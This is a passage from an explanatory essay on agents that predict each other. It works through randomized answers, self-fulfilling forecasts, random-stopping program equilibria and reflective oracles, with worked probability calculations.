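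Searching in a better order wouldn't help A with Q, because the search always fails and A has to check every string up to its limit before it can print "no". Anyone who trusts the formal system can predict that answer with a few lines of reasoning, but no computer could ever finish the search if A's limit were even 1,000 characters.

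## Does chance give the question an answer?

When A copies B's answer and B reverses A's, the equations *a* = *b* and *b* = not-*a* have no yes/no solution. They do have one if the agents can toss coins and we let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that A and B answer yes. Copying B then means answering yes as often as B does, and reversing A means answering yes as often as A answers no:

*a* = *b*, *b* = 1 − *a*.

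So *a* = 1 − *a*, and both probabilities are one half.

If each agent answers by tossing its own fair coin, the four possible pairs of answers come up equally often. A is right in two of them and B in the other two. Each agent is therefore right half the time, but every pair still contains one wrong answer, because the parity rule applies to random answers too.

Before B tosses its coin, the two programs fix only how likely B is to answer yes, not whether it will, so Q isn't determinate.

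### Forecasts that change what people do

Economists came across the same equations when they asked whether a published forecast can come true if people react to it. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can make it false. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed, using a commodity's price as their example. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in the same year.

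Suppose a candidate would get 65 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support the underdog, so the candidate loses half a point for every point the forecast is above 50. A forecast of 65 percent would be wrong, because the candidate would get only 57.5. But a forecast of 60 percent would be right, because the candidate would lose five points and get 60.

We can see why such a forecast exists by drawing a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. A curve shows the result each forecast would produce, and a forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to several quantities at once,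 such as the vote shares of several parties or the probabilities *a* and *b*.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty is private prediction, which means working out what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster also has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may exist without anybody being able to find it, or it may not exist at all. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies can have no correct forecast, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

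Palacio-Vera's model has "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A is a tracker and B is a hermit. In a large group of hermits, a forecast that half of them will drive to work can come true, because some can drive while others stay at home. B is a single agent and must print one word, so only its probability of answering yes can be a half.

### When the response jumps

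Probabilities don't help if the response to a forecast is abrupt. Suppose we tell the box with two lights how likely its red light is to come on. If we say more than 50 percent, it turns on the green light, and otherwise it turns on the red one. Every forecast is then wrong, because the chance of red is 100 percent after any forecast up to 50 percent and zero after any higher one.

B can behave like this box. If A tosses at most a hundred coins, B can in principle go through every possible outcome and calculate *a*. It can then print "no" if *a* is at least one half, and "yes" otherwise. No such A can answer "yes" exactly as often as this B does. A can still be right half the time by tossing a fair coin, since B can't predict how the coin will land.

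A forecaster can also use chance. In an example from Perdomo (2025), *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster chooses at random between 50 percent and slightly more, the average forecast equals the average result.

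The same trick works on our box, but only on average. If we choose at random between forecasts of 50 and 50.001 percent, the red light comes on half the time, but anybody who sees which forecast we chose can tell which light will come on. The accuracy tests in Perdomo's result for this kind of forecast don't detect this because they can't treat two almost equal forecasts very differently.

Perdomo also proves that, by publishing forecasts and watching what happens, a forecaster can learn a randomized rule that passes such tests. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how people will react. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The 1954 papers, by contrast, proved that a correct forecast exists but didn't explain how to find it efficiently.

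But passing the tests doesn't make a forecast useful. In Perdomo's example, the randomized forecast predicts the event no better than a coin toss. If the forecaster instead always says "0 percent", the event has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the forecast is slightly wrong but much more informative.

A forecaster who wants a good accuracy score may prefer a forecast that isn't a fixed point. A commenter on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that changing a prediction can raise the score in two ways, by making the prediction more accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

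### Stopping at random

A and B could run each other without getting stuck if each sometimes answered without running the other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. For Q and R, we can write:

```
A, when asked Q:
  with probability e, print "yes"
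  otherwise, run B on R and print the same answer

B, when asked R:
  with probability e, print "yes"
  otherwise, run A on Q and print the opposite answer
```

Each run tosses new coins. The probabilities of yes are therefore

*a* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*

*b* = *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*),

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = 1 / (1 + (1 − *e*)²).

If *e* is 0.1, A answers yes with probability 1/1.81, or about 0.55, and B with probability about 0.50. Both probabilities approach one half as *e* gets smaller.

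We can also get this result by looking at where the chain of calls ends:

| Calls before an agent gives its default | Probability | A prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | yes |
| 1 | 9% | yes |
| 2 | 8.1% | no |
| 3 | 7.3% | no |
| 4 | 6.6% | yes |

The answers repeat every four rows, as they did when we gave the agents a counter, but the row is now random. A answers yes slightly more than half the time because each pair of yeses is more likely than the pair of noes that follows it.

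The chain could go on forever, but only with probability zero. It has a 90 percent chance of continuing at each step, so the chance that it makes at least 100 calls is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and the chance approaches zero as the number of calls grows. The earlier proof that the agents never answer doesn't apply, because it relies on the same program always taking the same number of steps on the same input.

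The first call happens with probability 1 − *e*, and the chain then starts afresh, so the average number of calls, *L*, satisfies *L* = (1 − *e*)(1 + *L*). This gives *L* = (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9 calls if *e* is 0.1 and 99 if it is 0.01.

In February 2026, the podcaster Daniel Filan suggested to Oesterheld in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that this back and forth is wasteful. Oesterheld largely agreed, but said a clever compiler could avoid it by choosing the length of the chain at random and working out the result directly. For our A, the compiler could pick a row of the table with the right probability and print the answer in the last column.

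None of this makes A good at answering Q. With *e* at 0.1, it is right about 50.03 percent of the time. Nor could another program do much better in its place. If a program always answers, and answers yes with probability *x*, this B answers yes with probability 1 − 0.9*x*. As long as the two agents' coins are independent, the program is right with probability

*x*(1 − 0.9*x*) + (1 − *x*)(0.9*x*) = 1.9*x* − 1.8*x*²,

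which is never more than about 50.14 percent.

### Who can see the coins?

A learns so little from simulating B because the simulated B and the real B toss different coins. The simulated B may print "yes" when the real one prints "no". In the interview, Oesterheld describes a three-player game in which two players want to punish the third, Alice, if she defects. Without shared random numbers, Oesterheld says, what happens in their simulations is "all complete fiction". One of the two may see Alice defect while the other sees everybody cooperate, so only one of them punishes her.

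Simulating two players can also keep the programs from ever finishing, because the runs can multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues call this "a hydra of simulations". If *e* is 0.1 and each program simulates two others whenever it doesn't stop, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so there would be about 357 runs ten levels down.

Their solution is to give all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program gives its default answer if the first number is below *e*. Otherwise it deletes that number and passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates, so all the simulations stop at the same level.

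If A and B use such a list, the position of the first number below *e* acts as their counter. A is right if that position is odd, and B is right if it is even. With *e* at 0.1, A is right about 52.6 percent of the time.

A can't use the shared list to find out exactly what B will print. It would have to run B on the whole list, without deleting the first number. If B did the same with A, neither would ever delete anything. Both would stop at once if the first number was below *e*. The other 90 percent of the time, they would run each other forever, as they would without chance.

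If B can see A's coin tosses but A can't see B's, B can run A with the same tosses and print the opposite answer, so A is wrong every time. This can happen in practice because programs often compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the seed is in A's text, B can read it and reproduce the tosses.

Private coins protect A from this, but they give A no information about what B will do. If B ignores A and answers yes 70 percent of the time, A can run B thousands of times, learn that yes is more common, and always answer yes. A is then right 70 percent of the time. If A instead runs B once and copies the result, it answers yes as often as B does but is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So copying may not be the best way to answer Q, even when the probabilities match.

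### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

A halting oracle doesn't let two agents that share it predict each other, so Fallenstein and colleagues propose a different kind, a *reflective oracle*. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M answers yes greater than *p*?" M can toss coins and use the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules if M is sure to answer:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle always answers yes.
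- If it is less than *p*, the oracle always answers no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of yes from 0 to 100 percent.

A contrarian could ask the oracle whether its own probability of answering yes is greater than one half, and then print the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would always answer yes, so the contrarian would never answer yes. If it were less than one half, the oracle would always answer no, so the contrarian would always answer yes. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes half the time.

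The contrarian still reverses every answer it gets, but this no longer proves the oracle wrong, because the oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly *p*. Asking the same question twice and answering no only after two yeses doesn't help the contrarian, because the oracle can answer yes about 71 percent of the time. Two independent yeses then come up half the time, so the contrarian's probability of answering yes is again one half.

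Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for every such program at once. Their proof uses a generalization of Brouwer's theorem that allows a range of responses at a single point. In the graph for the box with two lights, this means drawing a vertical line where the curve jumps, which crosses the diagonal.

For Q and R, suppose A asks the oracle whether B is more than 50 percent likely to answer yes, and prints the oracle's answer. B asks the same about A and prints the opposite. If B were more than 50 percent likely to answer yes, A would always answer yes, so B would always answer no, a contradiction. If B were less than 50 percent likely to answer yes, A would always answer no, so B would always answer yes, again a contradiction. So B must answer yes with probability one half. A must too, since otherwise B would always give the same answer. Two players with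 a reflective oracle play Matching Pennies the same way.

The oracle is designed only to give the agents the probability of each answer. Neither agent can use it to find out which word the other will print this time.

The oracle also doesn't reveal whether a program stops. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the rules to programs that may run forever, but the extended rules leave some answers open. Suppose a program answers yes 30 percent of the time, answers no 20 percent of the time and otherwise never answers. When asked whether the chance of a yes is greater than *p*, the oracle must answer yes if *p* is below 30 percent and no if *p* is above 80 percent, but any answer is allowed in between. For a program that never answers at all, the rules allow almost any answer.

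No ordinary program can do the oracle's job, even with a coin. If one could, a contrarian could go through the ways the coin might fall, find out which answer the program was more likely to give about it, and print the opposite. The contrarian wouldn't use chance, so it would print the same word every time. The program would have to return that word every time as well, but the contrarian chose it because the program was less likely to return it. (If both answers were equally likely, the contrarian could just print "yes", and the program would be wrong to return "no" half the time.)

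The contrarian can do this because it can work out the program's probabilities. With a real reflective oracle, it can only query the oracle and see the answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable". A program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, but we can't in general tell when the approximation is close enough.

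### Which fixed point?

Q and R have only one solution in probabilities. But if each agent is asked whether the other will answer yes, and prints the reflective oracle's answer, the oracle's rules allow three solutions: both always answer yes, both always answer no, or each answers yes half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues show that this happens in games generally. For any Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. So even the probabilities depend on which oracle the two programs use. The agents also have to use the same oracle, and the 2025 paper says it is hard to see how to justify that assumption.

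With random stopping, the default answers determine the solution. If both agents copy and have the same default, every chain ends in that answer and the agents pass it back unchanged, so both always give it and are right. But if A's default is "yes", B's is "no", and *e* is 0.1, A answers yes about 53 percent of the time and B about 47 percent. Their answers match slightly less than half the time, and both agents are wrong whenever they differ.
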